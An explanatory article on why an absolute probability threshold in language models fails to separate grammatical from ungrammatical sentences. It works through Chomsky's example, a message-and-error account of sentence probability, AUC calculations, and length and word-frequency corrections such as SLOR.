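# Why a probability threshold cannot tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in language models

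## Sentence probability, grammaticality and the threshold test

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear gives the probability of the whole sentence. People write grammatical sentences far more often than ungrammatical ones, so a high probability looks like a sign of good grammar. The simplest test is to set a threshold and label sentences above it grammatical and those below it ungrammatical.

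Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang (2021), in *LM-Critic*, needed an automatic judge of grammar to help train a program that corrects errors. A fixed probability threshold would fail even on three-word strings, because OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "Better that it" a higher probability than the grammatical "Alice likes cats". They reasoned that the two strings are not directly comparable because they differ in meaning, so they compared each sentence only with slightly altered versions of itself.

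### How a language model scores a sentence

The calculation rests on the chain rule of probability, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give for a sentence of n words as

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Each word gets a probability in the light of all the words before it. The first word has none before it, so in practice a marker for the start of the sentence stands in front. Present-day models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.

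Suppose a model gives "Alice" a probability of 0.0002 as the first word, "likes" 0.005 after "Alice", and "cats" 0.01 after "Alice likes". (The figures are invented.) The sentence probability is then

0.0002 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

or one in a hundred million. Numbers like this soon become too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. With natural logarithms the three words contribute −8.52, −5.30 and −4.61, and the log-probability of the sentence is their sum, about −18.4. Surprisal is the same quantity with the sign reversed, here 18.4. The term comes from information theory, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) glosses it as the unexpectedness of an event: rare events have high surprisal and common ones low.

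Suppose "Better" has a probability of 0.001 as a first word, "that" 0.01 after it, and "it" 0.05 after both. The probability of "Better that it" is then 0.0000005, fifty times that of "Alice likes cats". Most of that difference comes from the words in "Better that it" being common. Yasunaga and colleagues warn that a model may give a string a high probability just because its words are frequent.

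Real figures behave the same way. Jurafsky and Martin work through a small model built from questions that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. It is a bigram model, meaning that it looks back only one word. For "I want English food" it gives

0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.000031

with the last factor standing for the end of the sentence. Put "Chinese" in place of "English" and the same tables yield about 0.00019, six times as much. The two sentences have the same structure and neither contains a mistake. The people of Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often, a fact that Jurafsky and Martin class as cultural rather than linguistic.

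### Grammatical, acceptable, plausible

A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules of its language, whatever it means. "The child seems sleeping", an example from Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), breaks the rules of English, though its meaning is easy to guess. A sentence's plausibility depends on how likely or sensible the situation it describes is. "The cats drove Alice to work" is grammatical but describes something that does not happen.

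Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to speakers, and it depends on grammar, plausibility and how hard the sentence is to process. "The letter the clerk the manager hired wrote vanished" is grammatical, but most readers will balk at it. It means that the manager hired the clerk, the clerk wrote the letter, and the letter vanished. Tubau, Etxeberria and colleagues (2020) note in *What Are (Un)Acceptability and (Un)Grammaticality?* that such processing difficulty leads speakers to judge some grammatical sentences unacceptable. Leivada and Westergaard (2020) point out in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* that speakers also accept some ungrammatical sentences. Many people miss the error in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" because the plural "cabinets" is right next to the verb.

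Nobody can observe grammaticality directly, so linguists mostly infer it from what speakers accept. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, describe this inference as a working hypothesis, which is safe as long as mismatches between grammaticality and acceptability stay rare. The "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" labels on sentences used to test a language model are therefore largely a record of somebody's judgments of acceptability.

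### The threshold test as a rule

Write p(x) for the probability that a model gives to sentence x, and δ for the cut-off. The test says:

x is grammatical if and only if p(x) > δ.

This threshold is absolute, meaning that the same δ applies to every sentence in the language. Using log-probability instead does not change which sentences pass, because logarithms preserve order and the cut-off becomes log δ.

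No threshold δ is perfect if even one ungrammatical string is more probable than a grammatical sentence. GPT-2, for example, assigns a higher probability to "Better that it" than to "Alice likes cats". If δ lies below both probabilities, the test wrongly accepts "Better that it". If δ lies above both, the test wrongly rejects "Alice likes cats". If δ lies between them, the test makes both errors.

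An imperfect test might still be useful if such pairs were rare. The area under the curve (AUC) is a standard measure of how rare they are, and it doesn't require choosing a value of δ. The curve plots the share of grammatical sentences that pass against the share of ungrammatical sentences that pass, as δ is lowered from a value so high that nothing passes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one.

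Suppose three grammatical sentences have log-probabilities of −12, −16 and −25, and three ungrammatical ones have −18, −22 and −30. The grammatical sentences at −12 and −16 are each more probable than all three ungrammatical ones, while the one at −25 is more probable only than the one at −30. The grammatical sentence is therefore more probable in seven of the nine grammatical–ungrammatical pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78. The best single threshold, anywhere between −16 and −18, classifies five of the six sentences correctly and misclassifies the grammatical one at −25.

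An AUC of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups completely, while 0.5 means that the score does no better than chance at telling which of two sentences is grammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to language models by pooling all the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a dataset and scoring each one separately. Pooling is necessary for a fair test because a threshold has to classify unrelated sentences.

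### Chomsky's two strings

The idea is much older than GPT-2. Chomsky cites a version of it from Charles Hockett's *A Manual of Phonology* (1955), on which linguists get their sharp line by treating very low probabilities as impossible and all higher ones as possible. Against it Chomsky set two strings of the same five words:

(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

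Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse. Any statistical model would then rule out both as equally "remote" from English. Speakers, however, read (1) with the intonation of a normal sentence and (2) as a list of unrelated words, and they find (1) easier to learn and recall. Chomsky also noted that after "I saw a fragile", the words "whale" and "of" may both have a frequency of zero in a speaker's experience, yet the speaker knows at once which one makes a grammatical sentence.

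Chomsky then made the much broader claim that if all sequences of a given length are ranked by how closely they approximate English statistically, the list will have "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list". Fixing the length matters because every extra word multiplies the sentence probability by a number no greater than 1, so long sentences tend to score low whatever their grammar. Otherwise, a defender of the threshold could blame length for the mixing. Chomsky also held that there appeared to be no particular relation between a sequence's rank and its grammaticality. Taken literally, that implies an AUC of about 0.5. A much weaker claim would be enough to defeat the threshold test, since any AUC below 1 means that every cut-off makes mistakes.

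In a footnote, Chomsky was more cautious. He would not call a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax unthinkable, but he knew of no proposal for one without obvious flaws.

Sprouse and colleagues reconstruct the argument about the two strings with some care. In outline it runs:

1. The meaning of (1) is anomalous, and so is the meaning of every stretch of two or more words in it. All of them are therefore very unlikely to occur.
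2. The same holds for (2).
3. A theory of grammar that rests on the likelihood of word strings must therefore treat (1) and (2) as much alike.
4. Speakers treat them as very different.
5. So the probabilities of word strings cannot be an adequate basis for a theory of grammar.

Put this way, the argument no longer depends on the strings being wholly absent from past English, only on their probabilities being low and close together. The probabilities are certainly low, and one can compute whether they are close together.

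### Pereira's reply

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, did compute it. Pereira argued that Chomsky's conclusion rests on an unstated assumption that a probabilistic model must give zero probability to anything absent from its training text. That is true of a model that only counts, since a pair of words that never occurs in the training text has a relative frequency of zero. But smoothing methods, which statisticians had known since before 1957, avoid this problem by taking a little probability from events in the training text and spreading it over events that are missing from it.

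Pereira's own model was a bigram model with one addition. Between each word x and the next word y it placed a hidden class c, one of sixteen:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x), summed over the sixteen classes.

The first word of a pair affects how likely each class is, and the class affects how likely each next word is. The model learns the classes itself during training, in this case on newspaper text. Because many words share a class, a pair that never appeared in the newspapers can still get a sensible probability from how similar words are used. Under this model, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order.

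Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, repeated the comparison to rule out the possibility that Chomsky's sentence had appeared in the newspapers. He used a cruder model, without classes, and books from 1800 to 1954. The sentence was still about 10,000 times more probable than its reversal. Sprouse and colleagues report a much smaller ratio, about 38, from a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The ratio evidently depends heavily on the model and the training text, but the sentence is more probable than its reversal in all three models. These results are enough to refute the claim that the two strings must be equally remote in any statistical model.

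Even with these results, a list of strings ranked by probability still mixes grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Pereira compared two orders of the same words, so differences in length and word frequency could not affect the result. A threshold test has to work without that control. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" must score higher than every ungrammatical string in English, including short ones made of common words, and the ratio between two strings doesn't show where either stands in the full ranking. If both probabilities were divided by a million, the ratio would still be 200,000, but both strings might fall below the threshold. Norvig observes that the models assign both strings extremely low probabilities compared with an ordinary sentence such as "Effective green products sell well". He counts this as a merit, because a purely categorical grammar cannot represent the difference,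 but it is a problem for the threshold test because a grammatical sentence gets a very low score.

Probability follows human judgment only loosely, even when the words are fixed and only their order changes. Sprouse and colleagues took all 120 orders of Chomsky's five words and asked people which order was more acceptable in each of the 7,140 pairs. They turned the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. Three orders were rated above Chomsky's original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". The ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the scores from trigram models and 0.44 with those from a recurrent neural network, an older type of neural language model. Very few of the 120 orders are acceptable, so these correlations mostly measure agreement about how unacceptable the others are.

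The same team also tested the threshold under generous conditions, on 300 types of sentence from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 230 from a syntax textbook. Instead of raw log-probability, they used a score that corrects for sentence length and word frequency. They tried 100 evenly spaced cut-offs and kept the one that agreed best with human ratings. The yes-or-no verdicts correlated with the ratings at between 0.38 and 0.54, compared with 0.78 for the linguists' published labels in the journal and 0.87 for those in the textbook. As Sprouse and colleagues admit, this comparison is a little circular, because linguists had based the journal labels on acceptability judgments. Their models were also small and trained on only 100 million words. But GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, still ranked "Better that it" above "Alice likes cats".

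## How the likelihood of a message enters the probability of a sentence

Even a model trained on enough text to match the true frequency of every English sentence would rank some ungrammatical sentences above grammatical ones. Hu and colleagues explain this by describing a speaker who has a message to convey, puts it into words, and occasionally makes a grammatical mistake. How often a sentence occurs therefore depends on how often people want to convey its message, as well as on whether it is grammatical.

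### From message to sentence

Call what the speaker wants to convey the message, m. Let G equal 1 if the speaker words the message according to the rules of the language, and 0 if the speaker makes an error. The probability of a sentence s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) × P(G | m) × P(m)

where the sum runs over every possible message and both values of G. The last factor, P(m), is the chance that somebody wants to convey m at all. P(G | m) is the chance that the wording comes out right or wrong, and P(s | m, G) is the chance that the result is exactly the sentence s. The formula needs a sum because one string of words can arise in several ways. "The moon emerges" is usually a correct statement about one moon, but it could also be a botched attempt at "The moons emerge".

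To keep the sum manageable, Hu and colleagues assume that every message has exactly one grammatical wording and every grammatical sentence has exactly one message. This is true only because of how they define a message. A message in their sense is a meaning together with a choice of wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages even though they describe the same event. When a sentence is ambiguous, they merge its meanings into a single message.

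Under this definition, P(m) reflects rare vocabulary as well as rare events. In an example from *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026), GPT-2 gives "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵ and the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 2⁻⁴⁹, which is 64 times as much. The ungrammatical string is a scrambled version of "The old snails died", and the death of old snails is hardly a more common topic than the death of old crustaceans. But few people would write "crustaceans expired" when they could use plainer words.

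P(m) need not match what can happen in the world. The formula describes text that people write, and it applies to a language model only if the model has learned what Hu and colleagues call "a reasonably accurate distribution" of sentences. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found that models sometimes give sentences about impossible events, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", higher probabilities than sentences about merely unlikely ones. Under certain conditions, every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at ranking the possible event higher. One plausible reason is that cars and brakes often appear together in text. For a model, a common message is one whose words and topics it has learned to expect, even if the message makes no sense.

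### What an error costs

On this account, a sentence is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, so an ungrammatical sentence can arise only through an error. The account therefore needs an error model, which is an assumption about how likely a message is to be worded with one, two or more errors.

Hu and colleagues choose a very simple one. The speaker makes a first error with a small probability ε, and after each error there is the same small chance of another. A message then comes out with no errors with probability 1 − ε, with one error with probability (1 − ε)ε, with two errors with probability (1 − ε)ε², and so on. At each step there are K different errors that the speaker could make, all equally likely, so any particular error gets only 1/K of the probability. The chance that a message turns into one particular string, d errors away from its correct wording, is about

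(1 − ε) × (ε/K)ᵈ

Each additional error multiplies the probability by ε/K, so faulty sentences tend to look much like the correct ones their writers intended.

Now take a grammatical sentence g with the message m_g. People can produce it by intending m_g and getting it right, or by intending something else and slipping. Write P(M₁) for the total probability of all messages whose correct wording is one error away from the sentence, P(M₂) for those two errors away, and so on. Then

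P(g) ≈ (1 − ε) × [P(m_g) + (ε/K) × P(M₁) + (ε/K)² × P(M₂) + …]

Because ε/K is tiny, the first term in the brackets normally swamps the rest, and because ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1. That leaves

P(g) ≈ P(m_g)

For an ungrammatical sentence u the first term is missing, since nobody can produce u by getting a message right. The largest remaining term is the one for a single error. If one message, m_u, accounts for most of it, then

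P(u) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m_u)

The grammatical sentence is the more probable of the two if P(m_g) is greater than (ε/K) × P(m_u). Taking logarithms gives the condition that Hu and colleagues derive for a correct ranking:

log P(m_g) − log P(m_u) > log ε − log K

The left side depends only on the messages and the right side only on errors. Since ε is less than 1 and K is at least 1, the right side is always negative. If both sentences are attempts at the same message, the left side is zero and the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. If the messages differ, the grammatical sentence can have the higher probability even when its message is rarer, but only if m_u is less than K/ε times as probable as m_g.

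Suppose ε is 0.01 and K is 100, so that one error lowers a sentence's probability by a factor of 100/0.01 = 10,000. Suppose also that a common message has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and a rare one 10⁻¹⁴.

| Message | Correct version | Version with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| Rare | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

For each message, the correct version is 10,000 times as probable as the faulty one. But the faulty version of the common message is 100 times as probable as the correct version of the rare one, so no cut-off can classify more than three of the four sentences correctly.

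### Where the assumptions could fail

Hu and colleagues state several simplifying assumptions behind the derivation. Besides pairing every message with one grammatical wording, it assumes that people usually get their grammar right, so ε is small. This is a safe assumption for edited prose but less so for the writing of people who have just started to learn a language. A model trained mostly on such writing would give ungrammatical sentences much more of the total probability.

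The error rate must also be roughly the same for every message. It can vary somewhat, as long as it varies much less than P(m). Hu and colleagues mention an exception, a message that requires three nested clauses, which a speaker is more likely to get wrong. Carelessly chosen test sentences can cause a related problem. One collection that Hu and colleagues used pairs a grammatical sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with the ungrammatical "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". If the ungrammatical sentences in a collection tend to have rarer messages than the grammatical ones, they will get lower probabilities for a reason unrelated to grammar.

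We can reduce P(g) to P(m_g) only if g is not a near neighbour of something that people say vastly more often. "Let's eat Grandma" is a grammatical sentence with a very rare message, but most people who write it mean "Let's eat, Grandma" and have left out the comma. With the invented numbers above, such slips would supply most of the sentence's probability if people meant "Let's eat, Grandma" more than 10,000 times as often as "Let's eat Grandma". The approximation would then be far too low, but the slips would help the threshold test by giving a rare grammatical sentence extra probability.

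The formula for P(u) ignores messages two or more errors away. This is reasonable unless those messages are so much more probable than nearer ones that they make up for the extra factor of ε/K per error. A badly garbled stock phrase might be an exception, because the nearest correct sentence may be one that nobody says, while the phrase the writer meant is three errors away and extremely common.

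An ungrammatical sentence can be one error away from more than one message. Futrell compares "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty". The second sentence is one error away from both the first and "The key to the cabinets is rusty", and both correct sentences contribute to its probability. Hu and colleagues assume that the combined probability of such neighbouring messages, relative to the intended one, is about the same for every pair of sentences. In practice, some ungrammatical sentences will have far more probable neighbours than others.

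GPT-2 gives Futrell's correct sentence only about 3.25 times the probability of the faulty one. The extra neighbour probably explains part of this small ratio. If each error divides the probability by 10,000, the neighbour could explain all of it only if people wrote about one rusty key some 3,000 times as often as about several. More likely by far, this particular error reduces the probability by much less, because people often make the verb agree with the nearby "cabinets". Using a single value of ε/K for all errors is a simplification, and the true reduction for common slips may be smaller by orders of magnitude.

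### The moon, Cordelia and the cabinets

Hu and colleagues illustrate their account with the eight strings made by choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerges" or "emerge". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The table below gives the number of word changes needed to turn each grammatical sentence into each of the five ungrammatical strings.

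| Ungrammatical string | From "The moon emerges" | From "A moon emerges" | From "The moons emerge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The moons emerges | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A moon emerge | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A moons emerges | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A moons emerge | 3 | 2 | 1 |

People on Earth mostly talk about the moon, sometimes about a moon, and seldom about several moons, so the three messages should become less probable in that order. Both grammar and message affect GPT-2's surprisals. They are lower on average for the three grammatical strings than for the five ungrammatical ones, and they tend to be lower for strings with the singular "moon". In one case the message outweighs the grammar, and GPT-2 assigns a higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

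The table shows why comparing "The moons emerge" with "The moon emerge" is unfair, even though they differ by only one letter. "The moon emerge" is also one letter away from "The moon emerges", which people say far more often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "The moon emerges" has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and "The moons emerge" has 10⁻¹³, and that an error divides the probability by 10,000, as before. "The moon emerge" then gets 10⁻¹² from people who meant one moon and only 10⁻¹⁷ from people who meant several. Its total is about ten times the probability of "The moons emerge", and almost all of it comes from people expressing a different message.

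Names and pronouns can produce the same conflict. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", because people write far more often about someone they call "he" than about someone named Cordelia. The ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" can likewise be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself". Its writer presumably meant either "She went to the store herself" or "He went to the store himself", and both messages are common. If together they are more than K/ε times as probable as the message about Cordelia, the ungrammatical sentence is more probable than the grammatical one. Hu and colleagues conclude that this ranking does not necessarily mean that the model fails to detect the error. Comparing "He went to the store herself" with "He went to the store himself" would be a much better test, because neither sentence contains the rare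 name.

A message can also be rare because it is long and detailed. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from a 2025 essay by Levy, Kim and Fox, "The science of language in the era of generative AI". One sentence is the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The other is grammatical and twice as long, and it describes a key so rusty that it would not go into the keyhole. Wang and colleagues consider the ungrammatical sentence almost certainly more likely to be used, because its error is common and the grammatical sentence has a complex and unusual meaning. Keys are often on tables, and the small ratio in Futrell's pair suggests that using "are" instead of "is" after "cabinets" lowers a sentence's probability only a little.

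### How the spread of messages limits a threshold

How often a threshold misclassifies sentences depends on how widely the probabilities of their messages vary, as a simple model shows. We keep the assumption that an error makes a sentence 10,000 times less probable, which lowers its base-10 log-probability by 4. We also assume that the base-10 log-probabilities of messages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. We then draw a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, with their messages chosen independently.

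The difference between the two messages' log-probabilities has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ√2. The grammatical sentence scores higher whenever this difference is greater than −4. The chance of that is the AUC:

AUC = Φ(4 / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Standard deviation of log₁₀ P(m) | AUC | Correct rankings when both sentences share a message |
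|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 100% |

The model in this calculation penalises every error by the same large factor, but its AUC is still mediocre, so a low AUC is not evidence that a model is insensitive to grammar. Hu and colleagues measured overall AUCs of at most 0.75 on real collections of sentences.

Standard deviations of this size are plausible, even though 3 on this scale means a factor of 1,000. GPT-2 gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", Futrell's variation on Chomsky's sentence, a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰. That is more than ten orders of magnitude below "The ancient crustaceans expired", though both are grammatical sentences of only four or five words. Reversing the word order of the sentence about thoughts lowers its probability to about 2⁻⁹³, a further factor of just eight. The ungrammatical "Snails died the old" is about two trillion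 times as probable as the grammatical sentence about thoughts.

The AUC is lower when errors reduce a sentence's probability by less. If every error divided the probability by only 3.25, as in Futrell's pair about rusty keys, the AUC for a standard deviation of 3 would fall from 0.83 to 0.55.

The calculation also assumes that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences draw their messages from the same distribution, as they would in a collection of correct sentences and faulty versions of them. Hu and colleagues show that the AUC must then be above 0.5. The difference in probability between two messages from the same distribution is as likely to be positive as negative, and the error lowers the probability of the ungrammatical sentence, so the grammatical sentence is more likely to have the higher probability. Under these conditions, Chomsky's claim that rank and grammaticality have no particular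 relation is too strong, though it is nearly true when the messages vary enough in probability.

In a collection of unrelated sentences, the messages need not be equally probable. Suppose the messages of the ungrammatical sentences are typically a million times as probable as those of the grammatical ones. With a standard deviation of 3, the AUC would be about 0.32, so guessing that the less probable sentence is the grammatical one would be right more often than guessing the opposite.

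### What a better model changes

A better language model gives more of its probability to grammatical sentences, so it has a lower ε. Each tenfold reduction in ε adds 1 to the 4 in the formula for the AUC. If the base-10 log probabilities of messages have a standard deviation of 6, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.72. To reach an AUC of 0.99 this way, ε would have to fall to about two in a billion billion.

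A model that predicts human writing well could not have an error rate that low. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, and people make mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that sentences like the one about the key and the cabinets occur frequently in ordinary text. A model that treated them as practically impossible would predict that text worse. Hu and colleagues add that a useful model must be able to interpret the ungrammatical sentences people type, so giving them zero probability would be undesirable.

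It is less clear how a better model changes the spread of messages, but Hu and colleagues expect it to narrow the spread, if anything, because it gives more probability to plausible meanings and so raises the lower end of the range. This should also improve the AUC. But better training can only remove the part of the spread that comes from errors in the model's estimates of how common messages are, not the part that comes from real differences in what people write about. "He went to the store" is far more common than "Cordelia went to the store", and a model that gave them equal probabilities would be a worse model of English.

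Sentence length rules out a perfect threshold even without these assumptions about messages and errors. The probabilities of all sentences add up to no more than 1, so fewer than 1/δ sentences can have a probability above a cut-off δ. But English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since a speaker can always add another clause, so any cut-off above zero must reject all but a finite number of them. Hu and colleagues observe that, for the same reason, if even one ungrammatical string has a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must have lower probabilities.

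A probability threshold could separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings only if every ungrammatical string had zero probability and every grammatical one had more. Some linguistic theories imply that an ideal grammar would assign probabilities this way. Language models cannot, because they give every string at least a little probability.

### Writing grammatically and judging grammaticality

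This overlap is hard to reconcile with the fact that language models rarely write ungrammatical sentences. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) examined words in GPT-2's output that did not occur in its training text, a difficult case because the model could not have copied them. GPT-2 used 94% of these words in grammatically correct contexts. Its errors, such as "the manicure that I did for Sally-themed a year ago", still outnumbered those in the baseline text.

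Hu and colleagues find the contrast counterintuitive and compare it to the "generative AI paradox", other researchers' name for the finding that a model may be able to create something it cannot understand. They also compare it to results in the mathematical theory of language learning. Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980 showed that a learner who sees only sample sentences cannot identify the language they come from, except in highly constrained cases. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, given any countable list of candidate languages, such a learner can still generate new sentences of the right one. Generation is easier because the learner can produce only sentences that are certain to be correct and avoid the doubtful ones, whereas identifying the language requires settling every doubtful case.

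A probability threshold would fail even for a model that had nothing left to learn. The comparison with learning theory is therefore only suggestive, since those theorems concern what a learner can work out from examples. The account in terms of messages and errors explains the failure more directly, by distinguishing how likely people are to write a sentence from how grammatical they judge it to be.

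A model that generates sentences by sampling produces each one in proportion to its probability. Ungrammatical sentences arise only through errors, so their total probability is at most about ε. If ε is 0.01, no more than about one sentence in a hundred is ungrammatical. This holds even if many ungrammatical strings are more probable than some rare grammatical sentence, because none of them will appear often. In an AUC, by contrast, every sentence in the collection counts equally, so a grammatical sentence that the model would generate once in a trillion trillion attempts counts as much as one it generates often.

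A hypothetical language has 100 messages at each of four levels of probability. Each message has a probability of just under 10⁻² at the top level, and 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻²⁰ at the levels below. Errors work as before, with ε = 0.01, and any particular error makes a sentence 10,000 times less probable. Nearly everything the model writes will express one of the 100 most common messages, and about 99% of its sentences will be grammatical.

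In a collection that contains one correct and one faulty version of each of the 400 messages, the same model gives the correct versions probabilities of roughly 10⁻², 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻²⁰, and the faulty ones 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻²⁴. A correct sentence from the top level is more probable than any faulty sentence, but one from the bottom level is more probable only than faulty sentences from its own level. The correct sentence has the higher probability in ten of the sixteen combinations of levels, which gives an AUC of about 0.63. Three quarters of the sentences in this collection have messages that the model would express about once in a million sentences or less.

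## How well thresholds perform, with and without corrections for length and word frequency

### Length

As the previous section showed, sentence length alone makes an absolute threshold fail, because fewer than 1/δ strings can have a probability above a threshold δ. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) point out in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* that a threshold of 0.01 would leave English with at most 100 grammatical sentences. Even a threshold of 0.0000005, the invented probability of "Better that it", would let fewer than two million strings pass.

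Two million is a small number of sentences. The British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, contains almost five million. Lau and colleagues cite a 16-word sentence about hunters that occurs in it once. Speakers found the sentence nearly perfect, rating it 3.69 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. But nobody would expect to find the same sentence in a new collection of that size, so its probability must be far below one in five million.

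Probability falls quickly as sentences get longer. "Alice likes cats" had a probability of about 10⁻⁸. If "Bob keeps dogs" is equally probable, "Alice likes cats and Bob keeps dogs" has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, although it is just as grammatical as its two halves.

The simplest correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of words, which gives the mean log-probability. For "Alice likes cats" this is −18.4 / 3, or about −6.1. Joining two sentences with similar means produces a longer sentence with roughly the same mean, so infinitely many sentences can pass a cut-off on this score and the 1/δ argument no longer applies.

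Averaging over words shrinks the effect of an error in a long sentence, though. An error that makes a sentence 10,000 times less probable lowers its natural log-probability by 9.2. This lowers the mean by 3.1 in a three-word sentence but by only 0.3 in a thirty-word sentence. A long sentence with an error can therefore easily have a higher mean than a short sentence without one.

### Word frequency and the five scores

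Most words are rare. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which introduces a grammar test with controlled word frequencies, notes that a small number of words make up most of any text. In an example from Lau and colleagues, "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but "yak" is much less probable than "cat". Dividing by length does not correct for this, because both sentences have four words.

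Hu and colleagues tested five scores that correct for length, word frequency, both or neither. In these scores, p(s) is the probability the model gives sentence s, N is the number of tokens in s, V is the size of the model's vocabulary, and q(w) is the frequency of token w in ordinary text. Σ log q(w) is the sum of the log-frequencies of all the tokens in s.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | log p(s) |
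| Bayes factor, uniform | log p(s) + N log V |
| Bayes factor, unigram | log p(s) − Σ log q(w) |
| SLOR | [log p(s) − Σ log q(w)] / N |
| Mean log-probability | log p(s) / N |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses explain the same observation. Here the observation is the sentence, and the hypotheses are that it came from the language model or that it came from drawing tokens at random. In the uniform version, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to be drawn, while in the unigram version, each token's probability is proportional to its frequency. Both formulas give the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so a positive score means that the language model explains the sentence better than random drawing does.

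SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, is the unigram Bayes factor divided by sentence length. Suppose the three words of "Alice likes cats" occur 20, 50 and 30 times per million words. Their log-frequencies add up to −31.1, so the sentence's SLOR is (−18.4 + 31.1) / 3, or 4.2. The words of "Better that it" are much more common. Their log-frequencies add up to perhaps −16.8, which gives a SLOR of (−14.5 + 16.8) / 3, or 0.8.

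The table adds a longer sentence and an ungrammatical version of it, in which "them" replaces "they" and makes the sentence 10,000 times less probable. The log-probability of the correct version is −35.0, and the log-frequencies of its words add up to −73.5. These figures are also invented, except for V, which is 50,257, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. Each word counts as one token.

| Score | "Better that it" (ungrammatical) | "Alice likes cats" | "Alice likes cats because they sleep on her bed" | "Alice likes cats because them sleep on her bed" (ungrammatical) |
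|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −14.5 | −18.4 | −35.0 | −44.3 |
| Bayes factor, uniform | 18.0 | 14.1 | 62.4 | 53.2 |
| Bayes factor, unigram | 2.3 | 12.7 | 38.4 | 30.2 |
| SLOR | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Mean log-probability | −4.8 | −6.1 | −3.9 | −4.9 |

The short strings score higher on log-probability, with "Better that it" scoring highest. The long strings score higher on the two Bayes factors, because nearly any stretch of English, even with a mistake in it, is far more probable under a language model than under random drawing, and each further word widens the gap. "Alice likes cats" has the lowest mean log-probability because its three words are all fairly rare. Only SLOR ranks both grammatical sentences above both ungrammatical ones, and a SLOR cut-off of 4 would classify all four correctly.

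### What a correction removes and what it leaves

Hu and colleagues explain why subtracting a baseline should help. The spread of message probabilities is what makes a threshold fail, and some of that spread comes from length and word frequency. Let X be a sentence's log-probability under the model and Y its log-probability under random drawing. If they have standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

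σ²(X − Y) = σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

This is smaller than σ_X² whenever σ_Y is less than 2ρσ_X. The baseline must therefore be positively correlated with the model's log-probability and must not vary too much. Both Bayes factors probably meet this condition, because sentences with low model probability tend to be long and contain rare words.

Suppose that base-10 log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 6, and that an error again subtracts 4. Without a correction, the bell-curve model of the previous section gives an AUC of 0.68. If the baseline has a standard deviation of 7 and a correlation of 0.9 with the log-probability, subtracting it reduces the standard deviation to about 3.1. The penalty for an error hardly changes, because replacing "they" with "them" keeps the sentence the same length and barely changes the frequency of its words. The AUC therefore rises to 0.82. If the correlation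 were only 0.5, however, subtracting the baseline would raise the standard deviation to 6.6 and lower the AUC slightly, to 0.67.
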